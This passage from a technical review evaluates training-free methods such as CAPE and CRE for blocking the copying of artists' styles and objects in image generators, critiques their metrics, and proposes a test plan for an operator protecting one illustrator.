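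The distant concepts for styles may have more in common with their target than those for subjects do, which could account for much of the difference. For the decorative artist Alphonse Mucha, the close group includes "vintage theatrical poster" and the distant group includes "pop art screenprint", both of which are kinds of picture. For an apple, the close group includes a papaya and the distant group includes a grasshopper.

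Results from Upman and colleagues are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. When they erased Van Gogh's style with their method, CARE, the FID between images from before and after the edit was 2.4 for Monet's style, 4.8 for Caravaggio's, 5.9 for Picasso's and 8.6 for Andy Warhol's. Warhol's style changed most, although it is arguably the least similar of the four to Van Gogh's and Monet's the most similar. FID also depends on how varied each set of images is, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it still gives operators good reason to check a new block against unrelated styles as well as similar ones.

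### Three prompts that isolate a style

CAPE (Contrastive Artist Style Purification with Eigenbases) needs no training. It runs the generator on three prompts, as in this example from Zhang and colleagues:

| Prompt | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Apples beside a ceramic jug | Van Gogh |
| Positive | A harbour with small sailboats | Van Gogh |
| Negative | Apples beside a ceramic jug | Maurice de Vlaminck |

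The anchor and the positive differ in content, so the features they share should belong to the style. Features that the anchor shares with the negative should belong to the apples and jug. CAPE looks for directions in the model's activations that are strong in the first comparison and weak in the second.

To do this, it records the activations in an early block of the U-Net for each prompt. Each run gives one vector per patch of the image. CAPE then calculates how the anchor's features vary together with those of the positive, patch by patch, which gives a covariance matrix $\Sigma_{AP}$. It does the same for the anchor and the negative ($\Sigma_{AN}$), and for the anchor with itself ($\Sigma_{AA}$). The score of a direction $u$ is

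$$J(u) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_{AP}\Sigma_{PA}\,u}{u^\top\left(\Sigma_{AA} + \lambda\,\Sigma_{AN}\Sigma_{NA}\right)u}$$

where $\Sigma_{PA}$ and $\Sigma_{NA}$ are the transposes of $\Sigma_{AP}$ and $\Sigma_{AN}$. The numerator rewards variation that the anchor shares with the positive. In the denominator, $\Sigma_{AA}$ stops a direction from scoring well merely because its activations are large, and the second term penalises variation shared with the negative. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2.

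Finding the directions with the highest scores is a generalised eigenvalue problem, for which standard software exists:

$$\Sigma_{AP}\Sigma_{PA}\,u = \rho\left(\Sigma_{AA} + \lambda\,\Sigma_{AN}\Sigma_{NA} + \epsilon I\right)u$$

Here $\rho$ is the direction's score and $\epsilon I$ is a small term added to keep the calculation stable. CAPE keeps the 15 directions with the largest $\rho$ and converts them into perpendicular vectors of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. With fewer directions, some brushwork and colour remained in the sample images, and with many more, the images developed unwanted textures.

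An invented example shows how the score works. Suppose the anchor has a variance of 4 along each of three directions:

| Direction | Covariance with positive | Covariance with negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushwork | 3 | 1 | 9 / (4 + 0.2 × 1) = 2.14 |
| Apples and jug | 1 | 3 | 1 / (4 + 0.2 × 9) = 0.17 |
| Common to all three images | 3 | 3 | 9 / (4 + 0.2 × 9) = 1.55 |

The brushwork scores far higher than the apples and jug, as intended. But a feature common to all three images, such as a light top half and a dark bottom half, also scores well, because the penalty is too small to cancel the reward. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 would help, giving scores of 1.00 for the brushwork and 0.18 for the common feature. The right value also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles, $\Sigma_{AA}$ grows by a factor of 4 and the penalty by a factor of 16, so an operator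 can't copy $\lambda$ from one layer or generator to another without adjusting it.

### Suppressing some regions more than others

A Van Gogh sky may be full of swirling strokes while a chair below it is fairly plain. CAPE therefore gives each patch its own strength of suppression. It measures how much of the patch's self-attention query, key and value vectors lies along the style directions, divides each amount by the largest in the image, and combines the three into a score $S$ with weights of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. The strength is

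$$\gamma = 0.6 + \frac{1.2}{1+e^{-40(S-0.3)}}$$

CAPE then subtracts $\gamma$ times the style component from the patch's key and value vectors. At a score of 0.2, $\gamma$ is 0.62, so 38 per cent of the component remains. At 0.4, $\gamma$ is 1.78, which reverses the component's direction and leaves it at 78 per cent of its original size. $\gamma$ rises so steeply with the score that patches fall into roughly two groups, though the edit changes every patch to some extent.

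In one test, Zhang and colleagues edited only a fifth of the patches. The CLIP score for the artist's style was 28.78 when they chose the patches with the highest $S$, 29.13 when they chose patches at random and 29.29 when they chose those with the lowest $S$. The ranking is as expected, but the differences are small. *Only-Style* (2025), a paper on style transfer, supports the general idea because it found that one fixed strength did not work consistently for all images. Its method finds patches that resemble the reference's subject more than the requested subject and adjusts the strength accordingly.

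CAPE leaves the queries unedited because they influence how the image is arranged. Zhang and colleagues compared versions adjusted to remove the same amount of style. Editing keys and values together changed the content least, scoring 0.052 on their perceptual measure, compared with 0.064 when they also edited the queries.

### Whether the directions represent style

Zhang and colleagues tested the 15 directions on new sets of prompts. They scored separately how well the directions captured what images in the same style share and what images with the same content share. The scores were 10.157 for style and 10.170 for content, so by this test the directions represent content as much as style. Swapping the positive and negative prompts, which should have produced directions for content, gave 10.152 for style and 10.174 for content.

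Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the close link between style and content, since a Van Gogh apple has a different outline from a Monet apple. Another possible explanation is that the directions mainly represent features common to all the images, as in the third row of the invented example. When the researchers shuffled the positive image's patches, the style score fell to 0.955. Shuffling destroys any match in layout but keeps the image's colours and brushstrokes, so the method apparently depends on features the images share at the same positions.

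The choice of directions also matters less than it should in theory. CAPE reduced the CLIP score for the artist's style by 2.7 points with its own directions, 2.6 with the swapped prompts and 1.7 with random directions. In a separate comparison with 15 directions, random ones had 75 per cent of the effect of CAPE's, and with ten they did slightly better than CAPE's. Much of CAPE's effect therefore seems to come from strongly suppressing part of the self-attention activations, regardless of which part.

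### Measures of style and content

The comparison with other methods uses four measures of style and one of content. One style measure uses Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), which are vectors from a network that Somepalli and colleagues trained on about 512,000 images with 3,840 style tags taken from captions. The network learned to give similar vectors to images that share a tag and to flipped, resized and rotated versions of the same image. The researchers left out blurring and colour changes because these would have taught it to ignore style. CAPE's CSD measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity between an image's vectors before and after the edit.

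Gram distance uses VGG-19, an older image classifier. Each channel in the network responds to a visual feature, such as a colour or a diagonal stroke. A Gram matrix records which channels tend to be active together, but not where they are active, so it describes texture without layout. The distance is the squared difference between the matrices before and after the edit, averaged over several layers.

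A CLIP score measures how similar an image is to a text. Zhang and colleagues report how much this score falls after the edit when the text describes only the artist's style.

LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person. It can't tell whether the difference comes from style or content, so Zhang and colleagues compare each image with a second one, $I_{\text{ref}}$, that shows something else in the protected style:

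$$C_{\text{style}} = \mathrm{LPIPS}(I_{\text{edit}}, I_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{LPIPS}(I_{\text{orig}}, I_{\text{ref}})$$

Differential LPIPS is the edited image's LPIPS distance from the reference minus the original image's distance from it. If the original is 0.60 away from the reference and the edited image is 0.75 away, the result is 0.15. The subtraction is meant to cancel the difference in content, leaving the extra distance that the edit created.

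To measure content, they check what share of the objects named in the prompt appear among CLIP's eight best guesses for the edited image.

An edit that ruined the image could score well on all four style measures. CSD and Gram distance compare the image only with its earlier version, so they measure how much it changed, not whether it still looks like the artist's work. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses this by measuring LPIPS against the artist's real works and asking GPT-5 whether the style is still recognisable.

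### How CAPE compares with other methods

Zhang and colleagues tested CAPE and seven other methods on seven artists' styles, using three prompts per style and five random seeds per prompt, for a total of 105 images per method. All the tests used text prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table includes the strongest of the other methods, among them SPEED and two versions of ESD. Higher is better in every column.

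| Method | Gram distance | Differential LPIPS | CSD change | Drop in CLIP style score | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | **0.149** | **0.152** | 0.248 | 3.01 | **97.5%** |
| MACE | 0.108 | 0.091 | 0.274 | **4.88** | 97.3% |
| ESD-x | 0.097 | 0.101 | **0.366** | 4.30 | 93.4% |
| ESD-u | 0.115 | 0.075 | 0.235 | 2.67 | 93.7% |
| SPEED | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.137 | 2.55 | 95.9% |

CAPE changes local texture the most and ranks third of the eight methods on both CSD and the CLIP style score. It leads MACE in recognised objects by 0.24 percentage points, but with 105 images, a single object could account for that difference.

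CSD is probably better than Gram distance for judging whether a picture resembles an artist's work. Somepalli and colleagues tested both on a collection of 80,000 paintings by 1,119 artists. For each of about 16,000 paintings, they looked up the most similar one among the other 64,000. The match was by the same artist 64.6 per cent of the time with CSD and 25.9 per cent with Gram matrices from one layer of VGG. Zhang and colleagues argue that MACE and ESD-x score higher on CSD and CLIP partly because they alter the whole image more. This is plausible for ESD-x, which also lost more of the objects, but less convincing for MACE, which preserved about as many objects as CAPE and reduced the CLIP style score much further.

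The sample images support the narrower claim that CAPE removes brushwork while keeping the layout of the scene. An operator who has promised an artist that the service won't imitate her may care more about overall resemblance, and the evidence on resemblance favours MACE. Zhang and colleagues also warn that CAPE may struggle with styles that depend on distorted objects or unusual composition. Picasso, one of CRE's four test styles, is an obvious example.

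### Replacing the prompts with pictures

CAPE names the artist in its prompts, so it can't protect an illustrator whose name the model doesn't know. An operator would have to replace each prompt with a picture. The anchor would be one of the illustrator's paintings, and the positives would be her other works, covering as many subjects as possible. If she supplies only one painting, the positives could be the plain images that Dong and colleagues repainted in each style to train their classifiers. But any hair or hats that Kosmos-G copied into those images would then count as part of the style.

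The negative example is harder to obtain because it has to show the same scene in another style. For VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues made these pictures by running Stable Diffusion on a painting, guided by maps of its soft edges and depth. They kept only the results that lost the style but preserved the content and composition. This method works better for Van Gogh's brushwork than for a style made of contours, because the edge map would carry the contours into the negative example and CAPE would treat them as content.

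The simplest way to use such a pair in CRE is to subtract one steering vector from the other. In the example with the woman and the duck, the portrait's vector is (2, 2, 0). A realistic version of the portrait might give (0, 2, 0), so the difference is (2, 0, 0). Projecting this out of the attention output gives the ideal result for both requests. Both steering vectors would use the same queries from the developing image, so their cells would line up automatically, whereas CAPE has to match patches from unrelated scenes. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this.

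Real pictures won't separate as neatly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStyle*, worked with two sets of pictures, one with different subjects in the same style and one with the same subject in different styles. They found the main directions for each set, and the two groups of directions overlapped for every kind of style they examined. They then tested ways of removing the content directions from a reference picture, using 24 references and ten prompts about unrelated subjects. An output counted as leaked if CLIP found it closer to the reference's subject than to the requested one:

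| Treatment of the reference | Outputs that leaked | Style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 27.9% | 0.485 |
| All content directions removed | 0.8% | 0.445 |
| Only content directions outside the style removed | 16.7% | 0.530 |

Lin and colleagues point out that similarity measures of this type also rise when an output copies the reference's subject, so the fall to 0.445 may not all be lost style. An operator who wants to block the style faces the same choice, because removing the overlapping directions damages the subject and sparing them lets some of the style survive. Yang and colleagues got leakage back down to 0.8 per cent, with a similarity of 0.474, in two further steps. Transferring each style at a spatial scale that suited it accounted for most of the fall, bringing leakage to 2.9 per cent, and limiting how strongly the reference could affect each layer accounted for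 the rest. *CLeaR* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that methods that edit features without training often lack stable control over the boundary between removing content and preserving style.

An operator would also need to know how often to repeat the calculation. Preparing CAPE for one artist and one prompt took 81 seconds, and generating an image then took no longer than usual. But Zhang and colleagues build the anchor from the user's request, and their tests with new prompts changed only the positive and negative prompts, not the anchor. If each request needs its own directions, the method would be too slow for most services. *TRACE* (2026) separates content and style directions in advance for style transfer, and its directions also worked on families of styles left out of the calculation. An operator might therefore be able to compute the content directions once and reuse them for every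 artist on the list.

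## Testing whether the copying stops and the rest survives

Dong and colleagues compared CRE on Kosmos-G with the unprotected model, Safe Latent Diffusion, ProtoRe and a prompt with an added instruction such as "without Van Gogh style". CRE had the lowest average rate of copying in every test. They measured only removal, and used sample images to show that the rest of the image survives.

### Blocking objects

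The object test used ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Dong and colleagues generated 500 pictures of each class with Stable Diffusion 2.1, then had Kosmos-G combine each picture with a portrait. A standard ImageNet classifier (ResNet-50) labelled each output with the most likely of 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of outputs labelled as the protected object.

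| Object | No protection | Safe Latent Diffusion | ProtoRe | CRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain saw | 50.6 | 18.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Church | 96.6 | 95.6 | 15.6 | 0 |
| English springer | 27.2 | 15.4 | 0 | 0 |
| French horn | 12.0 | 11.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Garbage truck | 52.6 | 30.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gas pump | 34.4 | 16.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Golf ball | 24.2 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Parachute | 43.2 | 27.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
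| Tench | 16.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **36.26** | **22.48** | **1.66** | **0** |

ProtoRe's average amounts to 83 of the 5,000 images, and 78 of those were churches. The two methods are nearly equal on the other nine objects, so the experiment shows a clear advantage for CRE only on churches, which fill most of the picture.

A score of zero doesn't prove that the object is absent, because the classifier gives each image only one label. If an image shows a man in a suit with a small cassette player beside him, the classifier may well label it "suit". This could be why it recognised so few cassette players even without a defence. It would also miss an English springer that the edit had turned into a Welsh springer, since ImageNet treats the two breeds as separate classes. Counting the top five labels, as Sun and colleagues did for ActErase, would catch some of these cases, but Dong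 and colleagues report only the top one. They write that CRE removes concepts "without leaving any trace", but they print just one example for each object.

### Blocking styles

For styles, Dong and colleagues had Kosmos-G repaint the 158 DreamBench photographs in the style of each of their four reference pictures. Their percentages are consistent with 1,580 images per style, or ten per photograph. They scored the images with their two style classifiers, based on ResNet-50 and ViT-base. The table shows the percentage of images in which each classifier detected the protected style.

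| Style | Scorer | No protection | "Without" in the prompt | Safe Latent Diffusion | ProtoRe | CRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | ResNet-50 | 53.9 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 47.6 | 11.4 |
| Disney | ViT-base | 39.6 | 44.2 | 36.6 | 29.6 | 1.3 |
| Pencil sketch | ResNet-50 | 19.2 | 44.4 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 0.7 |
| Pencil sketch | ViT-base | 15.5 | 35.9 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Picasso | ResNet-50 | 21.8 | 36.5 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
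| Picasso | ViT-base | 22.2 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Van Gogh | ResNet-50 | 44.4 | 60.4 | 26.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Van Gogh | ViT-base | 44.1 | 60.4 | 27.9 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| **Average** | | **32.6** | **47.3** | **24.9** | **14.0** | **2.1** |

Asking for an image "without" the style backfired, raising the average from 32.6 to 47.3 per cent. Dong and colleagues suggest that the language model in Kosmos-G has difficulty with the word "without", so naming the style would act as another request for it. Operators should therefore not add such instructions to users' prompts.

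The generator could already produce these styles from their names, which should have helped Safe Latent Diffusion and ProtoRe, since both rely on text descriptions. CRE's lead over ProtoRe was only a few percentage points for Van Gogh and Picasso but much larger for Disney. This fits how the methods differ, because "the style of Disney" covers decades of films that look quite different, while CRE works from the reference picture.

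### How far to trust the style scores

Dong and colleagues scored the finished images with the same classifiers they trained to detect protected styles. CRE also uses a discriminator's confidence to search for the causal period, so the search favours steps at which editing lowers that confidence. Safe Latent Diffusion and ProtoRe were not tuned this way. An edit can lower a classifier's confidence without removing the style, for instance by shifting the colours just enough to move the image into another class. Using two networks only partly guards against this, since both learned from the same images.

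The reference pictures made the test even easier. CRE apparently calculated its steering vector from the same picture that was in the user's request, and the classifiers had trained on versions of that picture. The test therefore shows that CRE can block the style of a picture the operator already has, but not that it would protect an artist's other works.

CRE's scores for pencil sketch, Picasso and Van Gogh average 0.7 per cent. The classifiers also flagged 3.8 and 5.1 per cent of the original DreamBench photographs, or roughly 1 per cent for each of the four styles if the errors were evenly spread. CRE's scores for these three styles are therefore about as low as the classifiers can measure, and some of the remaining "copies" may be false alarms.

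The Disney result is less certain because the two networks disagreed on at least 159 of the 1,580 edited images. ResNet-50 detected the Disney style in 180 images, and ViT-base detected it in 21. If ResNet-50 was right, CRE left the style in about one image in nine.

Classifiers may also overlook a style that an edit has only partly removed. Ignoring false alarms, the score is the share of images in which a person could still see the style, multiplied by the share of those images in which the classifier recognises it. CRE's score for Van Gogh was 0.57 per cent on ResNet-50. If the classifier recognises the style in 80 per cent of the images where it is visible, it is visible in about 0.7 per cent of all images, but if the classifier recognises it in only 5 per cent of them, it is visible in about 11 per cent. Dong and colleagues didn't measure how well their classifiers recognise faint traces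 of a style.

A fall from 44 per cent to less than 1 per cent is strong evidence that CRE changes the images substantially in the intended direction, but weaker evidence that a person would no longer recognise the painter.

### Four styles on the list

In another test, Dong and colleagues put all four styles on the list at once, though each request used a reference picture in only one of them. For Safe Latent Diffusion and ProtoRe, they named all four styles in a single description. The average score rose by 1.9 percentage points for Safe Latent Diffusion, 2.1 for ProtoRe and less than 0.1 for CRE. Dong and colleagues attribute the two larger increases to the text encoder, which may lose information from longer descriptions.

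However, only CRE used a classifier to choose which style to remove, while the other two methods had to work against all four styles every time. With the same classifier, ProtoRe could have used the right description for each request and would presumably have done as well as in the single-style test. The comparison therefore mainly measures whether the classifier recognises four pictures from its own training set. It is little evidence that CRE would work with a list of hundreds of artists, and Dong and colleagues name CRE's dependence on the classifier as one of its two main limitations.

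### Inappropriate content

Dong and colleagues also tested CRE on I2P, Schramowski and colleagues' set of text prompts that tend to produce disturbing images. Classifiers flagged 6 per cent of the images generated with CRE, 9 per cent with ProtoRe and 19 per cent with Safe Latent Diffusion. CRE had the lowest or joint lowest rate in all seven categories, which range from hate to illegal activity.

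Dong and colleagues probably took their figures for Safe Latent Diffusion from Schramowski and colleagues, whose published figures for the medium setting on Stable Diffusion 1.4 match them in every category. If so, the comparison is between different generators, and there is no figure for Kosmos-G without a defence. ProtoRe's 9 per cent is also about equal to the classifiers' false-positive rate, so the gap between ProtoRe and CRE is weak evidence of which method is safer.

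I2P is also unsuitable for testing copying from reference pictures, because its prompts contain only text and CRE's discriminator has no picture to check. The CRE paper doesn't explain when the edit was switched on or which example pictures represented a concept such as hate. The result suggests that CRE can reduce internal risk, but it provides no information about external risk.

A defence can also get a low score on I2P by producing images that have nothing to do with the request. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses this by using a vision-language model to sort outputs into four classes: safe, partial, full and unrelated. When an earlier defence called SAFREE suppressed all seven categories at once, 53 per cent of its outputs for harassment prompts and 50 per cent for self-harm prompts were unrelated. A classifier that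 checks only for harmful content would probably have counted most of these as successes.

### Altered reference pictures

Someone might upload a poor copy of a protected picture, deliberately or not. In their conference slides, Dong and colleagues show CRE working on five such pictures: a blurred one, a cropped one, an overexposed and oversaturated one, a photograph taken with a phone, and a portrait that Kosmos-G had generated in Van Gogh's style.

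They report no success rate. Even if they had picked the five examples at random, five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent. Some of the examples, such as the generated portrait, also resemble the classifiers' training data. A fairer test would use alterations absent from the training data and measure how often each one prevents detection.

### Evidence that the rest of the image survives

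Dong and colleagues used COCO-30k, a standard test based on captioned photographs, to illustrate how CRE affects unrelated images. They show six examples, each with one edit meant to block cassette players and another meant to block Mickey Mouse, but they report no score.

Schramowski and colleagues had measured the side effects of Safe Latent Diffusion more thoroughly. On the same COCO test, the FID between generated images and real photographs rose from 14.4 without the defence to 18.8 at its strongest setting, so the images became somewhat less realistic. In their user study, people rated the image made with the defence as equal or better in quality in about 63 per cent of comparisons.

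This figure counts ties in favour of the method from Schramowski and colleagues, who interpret it as a slight preference. If people had called a third of the pairs equal and split the rest evenly, it would have been 67 per cent. The study is better evidence that users saw little difference.

Dong and colleagues could easily have made a similar measurement for CRE by using DreamBench's score for resemblance to the subject to compare their style-transfer images with and without CRE. Under the scoring they used, a clean picture of a rubber duck and an indistinct yellow shape can both count as complete successes.

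### Other ways to supply a picture

A defence that performs well on text prompts can fail when the concept comes from a picture. *M-ErasureBench*, from December 2025, measured this for ESD, UCE and Receler, three methods that change the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Receler's training includes attempts to bring the concept back. The concepts were ten everyday objects and animals, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. An object detector searched each image for the erased concept, so the test was not limited to one label per image.

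Without erasure, the model produced the requested object in 96.1 per cent of images. The table shows how often the object still appeared after erasure. A learned embedding is a vector that represents the content of a reference picture, and an inverted latent is a noisy starting grid derived from such a picture. "With weights" means that whoever prepared the input had access to the edited model.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
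|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Learned embedding, without weights | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, with weights | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent and no text, without weights | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent and no text, with weights | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Users of a hosted service don't normally have the weights, so the rows without weights are more relevant to an operator. In those rows, Receler held up well against attacks using learned embeddings but not against those using inverted latents.

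The high rates for inverted latents partly reflect how much of the original picture they preserve. With no text to change the result, the model largely reconstructs that picture, so a user who started with a picture of an airplane gains little by getting it back. The finding matters more for a service that lets users make small changes to a picture, because most of the protected content could survive those changes.

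The researchers didn't test CRE or any styles, so their figures can't be applied directly to CRE. CRE may still miss a concept that is already in the starting grid, because it subtracts the concept from the output of cross-attention, and a concept in the grid doesn't have to come through those layers. If a service accepts pictures in more than one way, the operator should check every picture a user supplies and test each route separately.

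*M-ErasureBench* also introduces IRECE, an add-on for all three methods. About a fifth of the way through denoising, IRECE uses cross-attention maps to find the parts of the image that respond to the concept's name. It replaces those parts with fresh noise before denoising continues. On inverted latents, with access to the weights and no text, IRECE reduced the rate from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent for ESD, from 94.9 to 54.4 per cent for UCE and from 94.4 to 42.2 per cent for Receler.

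This is a large improvement, though cars still appeared in 63 to 82 per cent of images, depending on the method. IRECE is also poorly suited to styles. A style usually covers the whole image, so the add-on would have to replace nearly everything with noise, including the subject the user wants to keep.

### A test plan for one illustrator

Suppose an operator wants to protect an illustrator who has supplied 40 of her works. The operator uses ten of them to build the block and sets aside the other 30 for testing. A reasonable plan would include these tests:

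| Test | Requests | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The 30 unseen works, each applied to 20 varied photographs | How often people still recognise her style |
| Altered uploads | The same works after cropping, blurring and rephotographing | How often the detector misses them |
| Other styles | Works by her closest colleagues and by very different artists | False alarms, and damage to the output |
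| Harmless requests | Several thousand ordinary uploads | False alarms |
| Preservation | The blocking requests, with the block on and off | Whether the requested subject is intact |

The operator should generate each image with and without the block from the same random starting point. Comparing the two versions shows which images would have contained the artist's style without the block, and what else the edit changed.

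Tests need to count refusals separately. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 generators in March 2026 with 1,809 text prompts about characters, celebrities and logos. They recorded whether the service refused, produced an image with recognisable intellectual property or produced one without it. All 11 private models refused some prompts, but all 14 models readily generated recognisable material.

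Hoag and colleagues calculate both rates as shares of all attempts. Suppose a service refuses 90 of 100 requests and copies the style in five of the remaining ten. Its copying rate is 5 per cent of attempts but 50 per cent of the images it delivers, so an operator should report both figures. A test of CRE also needs a category for images that no longer contain the style but also fail to show what the user asked for.

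Results for the unseen works should be broken down by work and technique, because an average can hide large differences. In Ashton's experiment on art movements, accuracy for Surrealism averaged 51 per cent, but it was only 10 per cent for Miró and 20 per cent for Masson, and between 50 and 80 per cent for the other six painters. A block could likewise work on nearly all of the illustrator's ink drawings and fail on most of her watercolours.

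### Scorers and human judges

The model that scores whether the style remains should not also be used to detect the style or choose the denoising steps. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses a general image-and-text model that matches images to the names of 1,119 artists. This works for famous painters but not for an illustrator whose name the model can't link to a style. With so many names, the model might also match an image to a close contemporary of the target when the target's style is still visible. For an unknown illustrator, the operator could train a separate classifier, built on a different network, with works that weren't used to build the detector.

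A CLIP score is a poor measure of whether a style has been removed. *EGLOCE* (2026) attributes its limited success with styles to CLIP, which captures what an image shows but largely misses fine texture, such as Van Gogh's brushstrokes. An edit can therefore lower the CLIP score without visibly changing the image.

Lokesh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *StyleJudge*, compared several automatic measures with human ratings of style transfer. On 728 pairs of images, the correlation with the ratings was 0.17 for CLIP similarity and 0.04 for Gram matrices. For LPIPS, scored so that higher meant closer to the original photograph, it was −0.40, because a successful transfer changes the photograph a lot. Their own model, which is given two examples of the intended style before it scores an image, reached 0.29, which accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

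The human ratings were unreliable, which limits how well any measure could have matched them. Only one person rated each pair, and all three raters were on the research team and had no formal training in art. In a pilot study, the correlation between two raters was just 0.25. The results are a reason not to rely on a single automatic score, but they don't show how good each measure is.

StyleJudge would be useful for testing a block because it scores style, content and image quality separately. An edit that removed a style by ruining the picture would get a low quality score. Lokesh and colleagues also generated sequences of ten images that change gradually from a plain photograph to a fully stylised version. An operator could use such sequences to find how faint a style can become before the scorer stops detecting it.

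Choi and colleagues provide a good model for the human test. Their 30 participants chose among five artists and could look at real works by each throughout the task. They saw the generated images in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Pairs of participants agreed 68 per cent of the time. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59.

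For the illustrator, the judges' choices should include "none of these" and the illustrators whose styles are closest to hers, since judges could too easily tell her work from Rembrandt's or Warhol's. The test also needs some images that Kosmos-G made without any of her work. If judges attribute 8 per cent of those to her, a rate of 10 per cent after blocking may mean that very little of her style remains.

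### Neighbouring styles and harmless requests

A method can remove a style effectively by damaging everything else. When Upman and colleagues tried to remove Picasso's style, a negative prompt achieved a better removal score than their own method, CARE. But the negative prompt also changed several other artists' styles, with an FID above 90 between images from before and after the edit, compared with at most 7.5 for CARE. An operator should therefore always report removal and preservation together.

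Styles that resemble the protected one are most obviously at risk. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found that erasing one artist's style could also erase closely related ones. It also found general defects, such as distorted body parts and a lack of sharpness, in images of concepts that should have been unaffected. Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason to test distant styles as well.

CRE is easier to test on harmless requests than methods that change the weights. It leaves unflagged requests alone, so the operator can count false alarms without generating any images. To measure the harm from a false alarm, the operator can switch the edit on for a sample of harmless requests and ask people to compare the images with and without it.

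### How many pictures to test

Dong and colleagues report averages over five random seeds but no error bars. When a test finds no failures in $n$ independent trials, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no failures in 500 images is still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.6 per cent, which could mean 6,000 copies in a million requests for the same object.

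Even this is optimistic when the model seldom copies the concept without a defence. The classifier recognised a cassette player in only 26 of the 500 unprotected images (5.2 per cent). If CRE had prevented all 26 copies, its failure rate on requests that would otherwise produce a recognisable copy could still plausibly be as high as 11 per cent. For churches, with 483 recognisable copies, the same upper limit would be about 0.6 per cent.

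Images made from the same reference picture are not independent either, because the block might fail consistently on certain works, such as those with an unusual palette. The plan above gives 600 images from 30 works and 20 photographs, but the failure rate could be well above the 0.5 per cent limit that zero failures in 600 independent images would imply. If the block succeeds on all 30 works, it could still fail on up to 9.5 per cent of the illustrator's other works. Lowering that figure to 5 per cent would require 59 unseen works without a failure, which may be more than the operator can supply. CRE's style experiments used one reference picture per style. By the same calculation, success on a single picture is compatible with failure on up to 95 per cent of an artist's other works.

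## Applying the method to current image generators

CRE edits the cross-attention layers of a U-Net, and many newer generators have no such layers. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 are multimodal diffusion transformers (MM-DiTs), in which text and image tokens share the same attention layers. FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor in the FLUX.1 family, also processes the reference image in those layers. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) points out that erasure methods built for U-Nets, such as ESD and UCE, don't apply directly to these models. CRE doesn't either, though parts of it could be adapted.

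### One attention operation for everything

Each layer of FLUX.1 Kontext computes queries, keys and values for the text, the output image and the reference image, and joins them into single matrices:

$$Q=[Q_{\text{txt}};Q_{\text{out}};Q_{\text{ref}}],\qquad K=[K_{\text{txt}};K_{\text{out}};K_{\text{ref}}],\qquad V=[V_{\text{txt}};V_{\text{out}};V_{\text{ref}}]$$

The model then applies standard attention to the whole sequence, so every token can draw on every other token. Information flows in nine directions within and between the three groups, whereas in cross-attention it flows only from the prompt to the image. The model distinguishes the two images by giving each image token three coordinates, the first of which is 0 for the output and 1 for the reference. FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks, with separate projection weights for text and image tokens, followed by 38 single-stream blocks,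 with one set of weights for both.

For one patch of the output image, the result of attention is a weighted sum of three parts:

$$O=m_{\text{txt}}\,\bar o_{\text{txt}}+m_{\text{ref}}\,\bar o_{\text{ref}}+m_{\text{out}}\,\bar o_{\text{out}}$$

Here each $m$ is the share of attention going to one group, and each $\bar o$ is the attention-weighted average of that group's value vectors. The last term comes from the developing image itself, which causes trouble for CRE. Suppose the reference contributes (2, 0) to a patch, all of it style, and the image's own content contributes (0, 3), for a total of (2, 3). If the operator computes a steering vector by running the layer on the same painting, that vector will also be (2, 3), and projecting it out leaves nothing. Projecting out only the reference's part removes the (2, 0) and leaves the (0, 3). A version of CRE for these models should therefore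 split the output first and edit only $\bar o_{\text{ref}}$, though this is untested.

Such a version would also be slower, because the operator could no longer store the example picture's keys and values. The reference tokens in FLUX.1 Kontext take in information from the output image, which changes at every step. The operator would instead have to run the model a second time with the example picture in place of the user's, at least for the steps that need editing.

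A style can also reach the output indirectly, since the text tokens can absorb information from the reference picture and pass it on. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, much of the improvement from training on human preferences depended on changes to the text tokens before the image tokens used them. That experiment had no reference pictures, but it offers some evidence that text tokens can carry a style, which is a reason to test for leaks through them.

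### How long the reference picture matters

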